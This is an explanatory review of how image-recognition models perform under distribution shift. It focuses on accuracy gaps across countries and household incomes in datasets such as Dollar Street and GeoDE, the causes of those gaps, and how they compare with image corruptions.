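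Vision-language models, which process both images and text, still tended to have higher zero-shot accuracy on the examples that OODSelect chose if their in-distribution accuracy was higher, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness. These models had not trained specifically on either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution images, or may have seen both in pretraining, so the usual distinction between the two does not apply.

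*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives more direct evidence that vision-language models use shortcuts. It introduces SpuriVerse, a benchmark of questions about images built around 124 spurious correlations from real-world tasks. Even the best of the 15 models tested often relied on these correlations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with spurious correlations that were not in the fine-tuning data, but lowered overall performance.

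That trade-off could mean that shortcuts contribute to the models' usual accuracy, as the paper suggests. Fine-tuning on artificial images might also have damaged other abilities. The benchmark deliberately collects failures, so it cannot show how common they are in ordinary use.

### Predicting accuracy without test labels

When in-distribution accuracy is unreliable, other measures might better predict out-of-distribution performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten algorithms for making this prediction, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. The algorithms work for some shifts, such as synthetic corruptions, but none works for every kind of complex real-world shift.

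STAMP, the score that Mahbub and Biswas introduced in 2026, does not need any data from the test domain. For ordinary photos, it compares a model's outputs on 2,000 pairs from the same class with its outputs on 2,000 pairs from different classes. For X-rays, it compares successive images of one patient with images of different patients. The score is

STAMP = 1 − SV/AV,

where SV is the average squared distance between the model's output probabilities for matching pairs, and AV is the same average for non-matching pairs. If SV is 0.2 and AV is 0.8, the score is 0.75. The calculation takes about 12 seconds per model on one graphics processor.

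Mahbub and Biswas tested 27 ImageNet models and 44 chest X-ray models. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation between STAMP and accuracy was 0.984. It was at least 0.905 on four other image tests, including one with photos from households at different income levels. For the X-ray models, STAMP's rank correlation with average AUC was between 0.844 and 0.855 on three outside collections.

On those three collections, though, STAMP predicted performance no better than in-distribution AUC did, and the small differences between the two were not statistically significant. STAMP did help predict which models would do better or worse than their in-distribution AUC suggested, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. Part of its success may come from separating two types of model, since every conventionally fine-tuned model scored higher than every model with a frozen, differently pretrained network.

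STAMP did badly on a fourth X-ray collection, which tests only for pneumonia. The rank correlation there was 0.311, but it rose to 0.663 when the score was also limited to pneumonia. Mahbub and Biswas expect STAMP to fail under concept shift too, and when a model gives nearly the same output for every image.

A shortcut shared by most images in a class is a more serious problem, because it makes the outputs for that class more consistent. On the Colored MNIST training data, a model that uses only colour would score 0.66 on STAMP, and one that uses only shape would score 0.40. The colour model would therefore rank higher, even though it fails in the test domain.

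## Measuring accuracy by country, region and income

A model with high average accuracy can still work badly in particular countries. To check for this, researchers need to know where each test photo was taken and which countries had few photos in the training data.

### What makes a country underrepresented

A country is underrepresented in a dataset if its share of the images is well below its share of the world's population or, which may be better, of the relevant objects. For example, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, compare each country's share of car images with its share of the world's cars. They count the country as underrepresented if the first share is less than two thirds of the second. A country with 3% of the world's cars is therefore underrepresented if it has less than 2% of the car images.

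They applied this test to the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned collection of billions of captioned images from the web. For cars, 47% of countries were underrepresented, compared with 5% for islands. The average over eight kinds of object and place was 34%.

A small share of a large dataset can still be many images, since 0.1% of two billion is two million. More images do not guarantee more variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are less diverse and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

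### Where training images come from

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated which countries the images in ImageNet and Open Images came from. They used web addresses and accompanying text, which identified the country for about 2 million of the roughly 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%, although more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. The ImageNet figures were similar, with about 45% from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, but they are based on a smaller share of the images.

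Shankar and colleagues also asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled pictures of Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. The workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the pictures that classifiers most often get wrong.

Newer collections are far larger but still unbalanced. Basu and colleagues studied Re-LAION and two other web-scale datasets, DataComp1B and CC12M, in four steps:

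1. They sampled up to a million English captions from each dataset for each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens and beaches.
2. A language model picked out place names in each caption.
3. The language model chose a country with the help of a database of place names.
4. A classifier removed images that did not actually show the subject.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images that the method could locate. African countries had 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

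More than half of the captions gave no location, including over 80% of those for kitchens, living rooms and toilets. The origin of images is therefore least certain for household scenes, which are common in tests of accuracy by country. Regional shares also vary with the language of the captions, and South America's rose to 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish captions.

### How researchers collected the test photos

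Four datasets are common in tests of country shift. GeoNet has two main parts, GeoPlaces for scenes and GeoImNet for objects.

| Dataset | Photographers | Source of the labels | Images | Classes | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (MLCommons version, 2022) | Professionals and volunteers | Manual labelling | 38,479 | 289 | 63 countries |
| GeoYFCC | Flickr users | Flickr users' tags | 1,147,059 | 1,261 | 62 countries |
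| GeoDE | More than 4,500 paid workers | The object each worker had to photograph, with manual checks | 61,940 | 40 | Six regions, mainly 19 countries |
| GeoPlaces | Flickr users | Manual labelling, but web tags for the Asian training images | 409,693 | 205 | United States and Asia |
| GeoImNet | Flickr users | Web tags, with manual checks of the test images | 250,050 | 600 | United States and Asia |

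Dollar Street began as a project of Gapminder, which wanted to show how people live at different income levels. Photographers visited homes and took pictures of everyday things such as stoves, toothbrushes and beds. Each photo is labelled with the household's country and monthly income. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023), the income figure is based on each household's reported consumption and income over a year, adjusted for household size and local prices. It ranges from about $27 to $19,671 a month.

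Published counts for Dollar Street differ because researchers use different versions. The figures in the table come from Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022), in *The Dollar Street Dataset*, and from MLCommons' *Dollar Street* page. An earlier version covered 135 classes and 264 homes in 54 countries. Humans in the Loop's *Diversity in AI* describes another version, with more than 27,000 images from 50 countries, labelled by trainees of a foundation in Syria.

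Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, built GeoYFCC for domain generalisation, with 40 countries for training, 7 for validation and 15 for testing. They left out the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes so that pretrained models would have less of an advantage. They kept only countries with at least 10,000 suitable photos, which excludes the countries where Flickr has the fewest. Photos are grouped by where they were taken, so many may come from tourists; the most common label for Cambodia, for instance, is "temple".

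Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected the photos for *GeoDE* through Appen, a company that paid people to photograph particular objects. The photos had to be new and well lit, and the object had to fill at least a quarter of the frame. Each photo cost $1.08. *OT on the Map* (2026) found that 19 countries supplied 61,378 of the 61,940 photos, although GeoDE also accepted photos from other countries.

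In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) used the locations attached to Flickr photos to compare the United States with Asia. Their first search found too few Asian scenes, so they searched again with class names in six other languages, including Hindi, Korean and Chinese. GeoNet is much larger than Dollar Street or GeoDE, but it treats Asia as a single domain, so it cannot show which Asian countries a model performs badly on.

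### Six recognition systems on Dollar Street

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object-recognition systems. Five were cloud services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, as they were in February 2019. The sixth was a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, trained on public data. The test photos came from the version of Dollar Street with 264 homes. Removing abstract classes such as "most loved item" left 117 classes and 20,455 photos.

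For each photo, human annotators decided whether any of a system's first five answers matched the label. All the annotators were in the United States. DeVries and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, but they found little sign of bias when they looked at examples.

They then sorted the photos by household income into groups of about 2,370. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. All six systems showed this pattern, some with a larger gap. Average accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher for photos from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

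Poor households are more common in some countries than in others, so the accuracy gap between income levels could be a gap between countries. To check this, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 photos from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, which suggests that income matters even within one country.

The size of that effect is uncertain, because each income group in India had only about 200 photos. If accuracy in a group is 70%, the 95% margin of error is more than six points either way, even if the photos are independent. The Indian analysis also cannot show whether country matters when income is equal, which would require comparing households with similar incomes in different countries.

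### Geographic disparity and two alternatives

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, define geographic disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions. This is the same measure as the gap between the best and worst locations in TerraIncognita, and worst-region accuracy corresponds to worst-location accuracy. A third option is to calculate accuracy for each income group, regardless of location.

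The invented scores in the table show how these measures can give different results. Each region has the same number of photos, half from low-income and half from high-income households.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| Americas | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| Asia | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| Europe | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| **Geographic disparity** | 10 points | 20 points | 8 points |
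| **Worst-region accuracy** | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| **Low-income households** | 52% | 64% | 54% |
| **High-income households** | 58% | 76% | 82% |

Choosing model A over model B because it has half the disparity would reduce accuracy in every region. Model C has the lowest disparity and the highest accuracy in its worst region, but it is 10 points less accurate than model B for low-income households. The regional scores don't show this because every region contains both rich and poor homes.

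Nwatu and colleagues found that CLIP is much less accurate on photos from poorer households. They used it to rank all the Dollar Street photos by how well they matched the name of a topic. For a topic with N photos, they counted how many of those photos were among the N highest-ranked. For "toilet paper", these included 86.5% of the topic's photos from the richest quarter of the dataset and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Of the 199 topics with photos from all four income groups, 137 showed a similar trend.

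A model's disparity also depends heavily on the test photos. In Richards and colleagues' study, the best CLIP model had a disparity of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. The two datasets differ in their objects, regions and rules for photos.

### Too few households

The version of Dollar Street that DeVries and colleagues used averages about five homes per country. Photos from one home often share rooms, lighting and a photographer, so 400 photos from five homes contain much less information than 400 photos from 400 homes.

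Suppose a model is tested on 400 photos from five homes in a country. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and its accuracy in individual homes has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the country's score is then about 4.5 points. Treating the photos as independent would give a standard error of only 2.3 points.

Sampling error affects the gap between the best and worst countries more than it affects a single country's score. If 50 countries all had the same true accuracy and each score had a standard error of 4.5 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 20 points on average. A score may be unreliable if it changes a lot when a researcher leaves out one home. Resampling whole homes instead of single photos gives a more realistic margin of error.

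A pattern across several countries is more convincing than one country's rank. In Nwatu and colleagues' study, seven of the ten countries with the worst results were African countries with low average incomes, which is unlikely to be chance.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether regional differences in CLIP's accuracy on GeoDE could be due to chance. For each class, they divided the photos into six random groups 500 times and measured how much accuracy varied between the groups. In 31 of the 40 classes, accuracy for at least one region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results. After a correction for testing 40 classes, this was still true of 21. This is good evidence of real differences, although the test treats photos by the same worker as independent.

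### Mixing up region with income or class

A regional gap in accuracy can appear even if region has no effect. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy in low-income homes and 80% in high-income homes, in both Africa and Europe. If low-income homes make up 80% of the African sample and 20% of the European sample, the model scores 64% in Africa and 76% in Europe. The 12-point gap disappears when we compare homes with the same income.

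The choice of homes affects country scores in the same way. Photographers for Dollar Street especially sought out "poor and remote environments", according to a Gapminder description that Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) quote in *DIG In*. A country's score therefore doesn't estimate accuracy for its average resident.

Regions can also differ in which classes are common. Kalluri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photos of American scenes. Its accuracy was 56.4% on American test photos and 36.3% on Asian ones, a gap of 20.1 points. When they used similar numbers of images for each class and dropped the rarest classes, the gap fell to 12.9 points. For photos of objects, the gap fell from 19.4 to 15.4 points.

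One region's photos may be harder to classify than another's, so a model trained on that region's photos is a useful reference. On Asian objects, a model trained on American photos had 37.0% accuracy and one trained on Asian photos had 60.4%. This 23.4-point shortfall is larger than the American model's drop in accuracy from American to Asian test photos. On Asian scenes, the shortfall was only 13.4 points, less than the 20.1-point drop. Noisier labels in the Asian training data for scenes may explain part of that difference.

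### Poor matches with ImageNet classes

A model trained on ImageNet can predict only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers have to decide which of them count as correct for each label in the new dataset. Some matches in the list that Richards and colleagues used for Dollar Street are poor. The list matches "home" with "manufactured home", "ceiling" with "tile roof" and "get water" with "water jug".

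These matches can favour some regions over others. The only answer accepted for "roof" is "tile roof", but ImageNet also has a class for thatched roofs. A model that correctly recognises a thatched roof therefore gets no credit, and thatch is more common in some countries than in others.

If poor matches between Dollar Street labels and ImageNet classes cause a gap, the gap should be concentrated in a few classes and shrink when researchers remove those classes or have people judge the answers. Richards and colleagues tested CLIP with the original Dollar Street labels, so a comparison between CLIP and an ImageNet model partly reflects the difference in scoring.

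### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Label errors can hide a regional gap or create one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in one region and 70% in another. If 20% of the labels in both regions are wrong and the model's predictions never match the wrong labels, the measured scores are 72% and 56%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the model is 90% accurate in both regions but only the second has these wrong labels, the scores are 90% and 72%, an 18-point gap caused entirely by the label errors.

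GeoYFCC is the most vulnerable of the four datasets to label errors because its labels come from matching keywords in users' tags. Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, found so many errors that they kept only 68 of its 1,261 classes. They first removed classes on which a model had 25% accuracy or less on new photos from its training region, then inspected examples from the rest by hand. Low accuracy in the training region is one sign of bad labels, and relabelling a random sample from each region can confirm the problem.

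GeoYFCC also lists a photo once for each of its labels, which turns 1,147,059 photos into 1,809,832 examples. A model that gives one answer per photo can be right on only one of that photo's copies, so its accuracy over the whole dataset can't exceed about 63%.

Careful manual labels can still be ambiguous. Dollar Street sometimes labels things by what people use them for, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool, and "toilet paper" can mean grass or newspaper. DeVries and colleagues point out that such labels are more common for poor households. Whether a model should call a newspaper "toilet paper" depends on the model's purpose. A researcher who cares about recognising physical objects should report results with and without these classes.

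### Scoring only the first guess

Household photos often show several things, but tests usually give each photo a single label. For a photo of soap in a British home, IBM's system answered "gas tank" first and "soap dispenser" fifth. That would be wrong if only the first answer counted, but could be right under DeVries and colleagues' rule. For a photo of soap in a Nepalese home, all of the system's answers were about food, so it would be wrong under either rule.

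If the first-guess rule causes a gap, the gap should shrink when five guesses count. In GeoNet, the American model's gap for objects fell from 19.4 points to 14.5. For scenes it rose slightly, from 20.1 to 21.9, so extra guesses helped the model more on American scenes than on Asian ones. The first-guess rule should matter less in GeoDE, because its workers had to photograph a single, clearly visible object.

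## Why object recognition fails in some countries

A model may misclassify a photo of a stove because the stove has an unfamiliar design or stands in an unfamiliar place. The dataset may also label something "stove" that could reasonably be classified as a fire. Each of these problems lowers the model's score on a country's photos, but they need different remedies. The table gives an example of each main mechanism.

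| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects of one class look different | Candles in Asia have different designs from candles in the United States |
| The surroundings differ | Toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms in North American and European photos, but often elsewhere in photos from other continents |
| The mix of subtypes differs | Brooms make up more of the cleaning equipment in Africa, Asia and South America than in North America and Europe |
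| The same word covers different things | People in one country might call a seat a chair, and people in another might call it a sofa |
| The label describes an object's use | A photo of charcoal has the label "toothpaste" because the household cleans its teeth with charcoal |

Images of the same class look different between countries because the objects' design, surroundings and subtypes differ. Words and labels can also differ in meaning, which can change the right answer for the same image, a form of concept shift.

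### How the mix of stoves changes a country's score

Suppose a model recognises 90% of gas stoves and 40% of open fires, and the test counts both as stoves. In one country, 95% of the stove photos show gas stoves and 5% show open fires, so the model's accuracy there is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. In another country, 40% of the photos show gas stoves and 60% show open fires, so its accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%.

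The gap between the countries is 27.5 points, even though each type of stove is the same in both. Scoring gas stoves and open fires separately would show no difference.

Real gaps can have several causes at once. If the gas stoves in the second country also have an unfamiliar design, and the model recognises only 80% of them, accuracy there falls to 56%. The difference in design accounts for the last four points of the gap.

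In GeoDE, a collection of photos taken by paid workers, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 95% of the stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia, the largest regional gap for stoves. The workers' instructions defined a stove as an electric, gas or induction cooking surface, so open fires probably do not explain the gap. Differences in design, or in the mix of these three types, are more likely causes.

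### Measuring changes in surroundings and subtypes

Prabhu and colleagues studied both kinds of change in Dollar Street and GeoYFCC. They define context as the part of an image irrelevant to the task, roughly the background. Context shift means that the backgrounds of a class differ between regions. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced a model's answers showed that it was relying on the background in many of its errors.

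They define subpopulation shift as a change in P(x|y), the distribution of images within a class. Neither dataset has labels for subtypes such as brooms and mops, so they estimated the shift in four steps:

1. Use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to extract features from all the photos of a class.
2. Group photos with similar features into clusters.
3. Calculate what share of each region's photos falls into each cluster.
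4. Measure the distance between the two sets of shares.

For cleaning equipment, the clusters roughly corresponded to brooms, vacuum cleaners, mops and other items. Across classes, the distance between regions was much larger than the distance between equally large random groups of photos, so chance does not explain the regional differences.

Prabhu and colleagues then compared two models on photos from the target regions. The first was trained on labelled photos from those regions, while the second was trained on labelled photos from elsewhere and adapted to the target regions without labels. The second model usually fell further behind the first on classes with more subpopulation shift. The correlation was 0.44 for the 40 Dollar Street classes with the most shift and 0.39 for GeoYFCC, so subpopulation shift, as measured, accounts for about 19% and 15% of the variation in the gap between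 the models.

Even these figures may not isolate the effect of subtypes. The features describe the whole photo, so a cluster can also reflect a background or a style of photography. The definition doesn't separate these effects either, because P(x|y) changes when either the typical background or the typical design changes.

Kalluri and colleagues tried to separate these causes in GeoNet, their comparison of the United States and Asia. They split each image x into a foreground f, which contains the main objects, and a background b, and wrote

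P(x, y) = P(b|y) · P(f|y) · P(y).

A change in P(b|y) is called context shift, a change in P(f|y) is design shift, and a change in P(y) is prior shift, another name for label shift. Making the class frequencies similar removed only about a third of the American model's drop in accuracy for scenes and a fifth for objects, so most of the drop comes from context shift, design shift and other causes.

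How far accuracy fell for different groups of objects hints at those causes. It fell least for food, such as ice cream and bottled water, which looks similar in both places and appears in similar surroundings. It fell substantially for animals, which look much the same but live in different habitats, and for equipment and household objects such as brooms and sewing machines, whose designs differ. In one error, the model correctly focused on an oil lamp but called it a bouquet. In another, it relied on the background and called a kitchen an art studio.

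The formula assumes that foreground and background are independent within a class, which is often false. A gas stove is usually in a kitchen, while an open fire may be outdoors. If a model fails to recognise the fire, the formula cannot show whether the fire itself or the yard around it caused the error. Changing only the background of a photo would be a better test.

### What annotators saw in Dollar Street photos

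The most detailed study of these mechanisms is *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023). They asked people to record how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photos differed from typical photos of the same class.

For each class, the researchers chose three prototypes, normally the photos that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. An annotator compared each photo with the prototypes and marked which of 16 factors best distinguished it. The factors included pose, background, colour, shape, texture, lighting and occlusion (something blocking part of the object). Annotators marked 3.2 factors per photo on average.

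Pose, background and pattern were the most common factors at every income level. Texture differed most between income groups. Annotators marked it for 10.2% of photos from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

Gustafson and colleagues then checked which factors were most associated with CLIP's mistakes, counting an answer as correct if the label was among CLIP's first five guesses. Their error ratio for a factor is

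[P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor).

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among errors as among photos in general, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common among errors. Across all photos, the highest ratios were 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion and 0.73 for objects that looked smaller than in the prototypes. The table shows the results for the groups that differed most.

| Group | Factors most associated with errors |
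|---|---|
| Low-income homes | Texture (1.7), occlusion (1.2), darker lighting (0.9) |
| High-income homes | Smaller objects (2.8) |
| Africa | Texture (1.6), occlusion (0.9), darker lighting (0.8) |
| Europe | Smaller objects (2.8), multiple objects (0.7) |

The meaning of the 1.7 ratio for texture in low-income homes depends on the baseline. If P(factor) is the factor's share of photos from all income groups, which is roughly 5% for texture, then texture is marked in about 13% of the errors in low-income homes. That is only slightly above its 10.2% share of all photos from those homes. The ratio would then mostly reflect how common unusual textures are in low-income homes, rather than how hard they are to recognise. The study's overall ratio of 0.88 fits a shared baseline better than a separate baseline for each income group.

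Some of the association also comes from the choice of prototypes. The prototypes are photos that were easy for a neural network to classify, so each factor records a way in which a photo differs from an easy one. The published version of the study, *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, acknowledges that the analysis is not causal.

A comparison of two ResNet-50s gives somewhat better evidence that texture matters. One was trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photos marked for texture, the second network was slightly more accurate (29.3% versus 25.2%).

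The causes also vary by class. For sofas in Africa, texture had an error ratio of 7.2, while for bathrooms and showers there, background had the highest ratio. Roofs and ceilings looked very different in rich and poor homes, but pens and phones hardly varied. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for the quarter of classes that varied most with income as for the quarter that varied least.

Gustafson and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. For models trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the number of training images in a class had a correlation of less than 0.25 with accuracy. A shortage of particular subtypes could still be a cause, since a class can have thousands of photos of gas stoves and none of open fires.

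### How CLIP scores photos from poorer homes

Nwatu and colleagues used the alignment score to measure how closely CLIP matched each Dollar Street photo to the name of its topic. The table gives average scores for a small and a large CLIP model. The two models' scores are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a column.

| Monthly household income | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
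| $27 to $195 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| $195 to $685 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| $694 to $1,998 | 0.257 | 0.363 |
| $2,001 to $19,671 | 0.256 | 0.363 |

Scores rose with income up to about $700 a month and then levelled off, so the disadvantage is concentrated among the poorest homes. Across individual photos, the rank correlation between income and score was 0.35. A low score does not always mean a wrong answer, because the photo may match every other topic even less well. But when Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to search for the photos of each topic, it missed 86.5% of those from the poorest quarter.

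They suggest that objects vary more in poor homes, where people often have to improvise. To test this, they averaged CLIP's representations of the photos for each combination of topic, country and income level, and looked for the most similar combinations. Toilets in poor Nigerian homes, for example, resembled backyards in rich Chinese homes. For poor homes, 47% of the closest matches involved unrelated topics, compared with 33% for rich homes.

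This result is hard to interpret because the measurements came from CLIP. Objects in poor homes may really be more varied, or CLIP may be worse at distinguishing them. For some topics, the photos support the first explanation. For example, the photos for "toilet paper" include grass, leaves and newspaper.

High scores can be misleading too. CLIP gave high scores to some photos for the topic "get water" because they showed a lake or a puddle, which does not show that it recognised someone fetching water.

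### When the label is the problem

The annotators in Gustafson and colleagues' study could also reject a photo's label, and did so for 18.1% of the photos. They were all from Indonesia, so their objections might have reflected local ideas about what counts as a sofa or a stove. The researchers therefore asked 79 people in six countries about the disputed photos. People from the region where a photo was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from other regions.

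Unfamiliarity with local objects therefore does not explain most of these disagreements. The most disputed classes suggest that labels based on an object's use are a more common problem. In the follow-up, annotators rejected the label "toilet paper" 88.4% of the time and "refrigerators" 83.5%. The follow-up could still have missed regional differences, because its annotators never saw the labels that the Indonesian annotators had accepted.

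In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to name the object in each Dollar Street photo and compare that name with the photo's original label. On average, the name and label did not match for 38.25% of the photos in a topic. Charcoal, for example, was labelled "toothpaste" in a photo from a Malawian home and "stove" in one from a Togolese home. The percentage is approximate, because AI models both named the objects and judged the matches.

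The researchers then replaced the topic names in CLIP searches with descriptions of use, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of six percentage points per topic, but made the searches less accurate overall. For example, a search for objects that clean dishes returned crockery and cutlery.

### Is income or location the better explanation?

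Within Dollar Street, the evidence supports income more than region as an explanation. DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy rose with income even among Indian homes. Gustafson and colleagues found that the largest differences in appearance were consistently between low-income and high-income homes, while differences between regions had no consistent pattern.

Differences in income could produce much of the regional gap. By Gustafson and colleagues' counts, 55% of the African photos come from low-income homes, but none of the European ones do. If a model's accuracy were 67% for low-income, 83% for middle-income and 93% for high-income homes, and location had no effect, the dataset's mix of homes would give the model a score of 75% in Africa and 88% in Europe.

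GeoDE gives evidence that location matters too. CLIP's accuracy was 79.9% in East Asia, where most photos came from China, Japan and South Korea. It was higher in Southeast Asia (81.9%), where most came from Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, and in the Americas (84.4%), where most came from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Japan and South Korea are much richer than any of those six countries, so national income cannot explain why East Asia scored lower. However, GeoDE does not report the workers' own incomes, so it cannot fully separate the effects of location and income.

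Low income is probably the main reason models fail to recognise basic household goods, since poor families often use something improvised instead. Location may matter more for buildings, scenes and products with local designs.

### Which problems could more data solve?

More training photos can help with unfamiliar designs, surroundings and subtypes if they show what the existing photos lack. In the stove example, suppose new photos of open fires raise the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 80%. Its score in the second country then rises from 60% to 84%. If new photos of gas stoves instead raised its accuracy on gas stoves from 90% to 95%, the score would rise only to 62%.

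Searching in more languages is one way to find photos from more countries. DeVries and colleagues showed that searching Flickr for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi returns visibly different pictures than searching in English. *No Filter* (2024) found that pretraining only on images with English captions lowered accuracy on Dollar Street and GeoDE, most of all on photos from lower-income households. Including captions in other languages significantly improved accuracy on images from outside the West, but lowered it on ImageNet and COCO, whose images are mostly Western.

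Better models do not necessarily close the gap. Mahbub and Biswas tested models on 1,600 Dollar Street photos. They found that models with higher STAMP scores were more accurate at every income level, but the improvement was larger for photos from higher-income homes.

Extra photos cannot settle what a label should mean. If a model answers "fire" for 50% of open-fire photos and the test starts accepting that answer, its accuracy on those photos rises from 40% to 90% without any training. Training on data that defines a label differently can also lower a score. When Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced some ImageNet training photos with GeoDE photos, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 60% to 69%, but accuracy on stoves fell from 89% to 85%. A likely reason is that Dollar Street counts charcoal as a stove and GeoDE's definition does not.

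The right definition of a category such as "stove" depends on the purpose. A kitchen-safety tool needs to distinguish an open fire from a gas stove, while someone searching for pictures of how people cook may want both. A dataset can serve both purposes if each photo has one label for the object and another for its use.

Object recognition can also fail because a word's meaning varies between countries. If people in one country call a seat a chair and people in another call the same seat a sofa, a model given only the photo cannot give the expected answer in both. The developer has to accept both words, choose one definition for everyone, or tell the model which country's definition to use.

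## How country shifts compare with image corruptions

The claim that country shift is harder than image corruption can mean several things. The table lists five, with a short answer to each.

| Claim about country shift | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls further than on corrupted photos | Only for some models and tests |
| Progress has been slower | Probably on Dollar Street, less clearly on GeoDE |
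| No program can generate the shift | Yes, but the same is true of other natural shifts |
| Several things change at once | Yes |
| Remedies for corruption do not help | Mostly true of image augmentation, but not of better pretraining |

### Does accuracy fall further?

A change of country can greatly reduce accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View photos of storefronts. The 200,000 training photos came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all taken with a new camera system. Each test set differed from the training photos only in the year, the camera or the country.

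A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on new photos like its training photos. The error rate rose to 28.6% on photos from an older camera, at most 28.3% on photos from earlier years, and 56.7% on photos from France. The researchers point out that French buildings and storefronts look noticeably different, and the signs are presumably in French. The training data contained no French photos, so this result does not show how much accuracy a model loses in a country with a few training photos.

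Comparing country shifts with image corruptions requires models tested on both, and the table shows two. The CLIP figures come from the 2023 version of the study by Richards and colleagues. The other figures come from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large image model that learns without captions or labels.

| Model | Groups of photos compared | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photos | 18.0 points |
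| CLIP | Best and worst regions in Dollar Street | 17.0 points |
| CLIP | Best and worst regions in GeoDE | 6.5 points |
| DINOv3 | Ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photos | At most 8.0 points |
| DINOv3 | Europe and Africa in Dollar Street | 14.0 points |
| DINOv3 | High-income and low-income homes in Dollar Street | 21.3 points |

DINOv3's mean corruption error of 19.6% expresses its errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rate cannot exceed 100%, so DINOv3's own error rate on corrupted photos averages at most 19.6%. Its error rate on ordinary photos is 11.6%, which gives the limit of 8.0 points.

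For CLIP, the regional gap in Dollar Street is about as large as the drop from corruption, while the gap in GeoDE is much smaller. For DINOv3, both gaps in Dollar Street are clearly larger than the drop from corruption.

ImageNet-C measures how accuracy changes when the same photos are altered, whereas a regional gap is the difference in accuracy between photos of different objects in different homes, so the two do not measure quite the same thing. The gap between Europe and Africa is also not a drop from in-distribution accuracy, because the European photos are not the training distribution.

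The drop in accuracy from corruption also depends on how severe the corruption is. ImageNet-C has five levels of severity, and using only the mildest would make the drop smaller. Enough noise would reduce any model to guessing. It therefore makes little sense to say that country shifts cause a larger drop than corruptions in general.

The choice of homes also affects the gap. DINOv3's income groups follow *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which divides the natural logarithm of monthly income by three and rounds the result. This makes low-income homes those with less than about $90 a month and high-income homes those with more than about $1,800. Less extreme groups would probably show a smaller gap.

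### Has progress been slower?

The best-known evidence of slow progress comes from Richards and colleagues. They tested 98 models covering 16 types of architecture, from older networks trained on ImageNet to CLIP models pretrained on two billion images. For each test set, they plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the progress rate. A rate of 0.53 means an extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with about half a point more on the other test.

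| Test set | Progress rate | Total improvement across models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 points | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 | 37.7 points | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 63.0 points | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 51.8 points | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 73.4 points | 0.74 |
| Average of Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R | 1.44 | 62.8 points | 0.82 |

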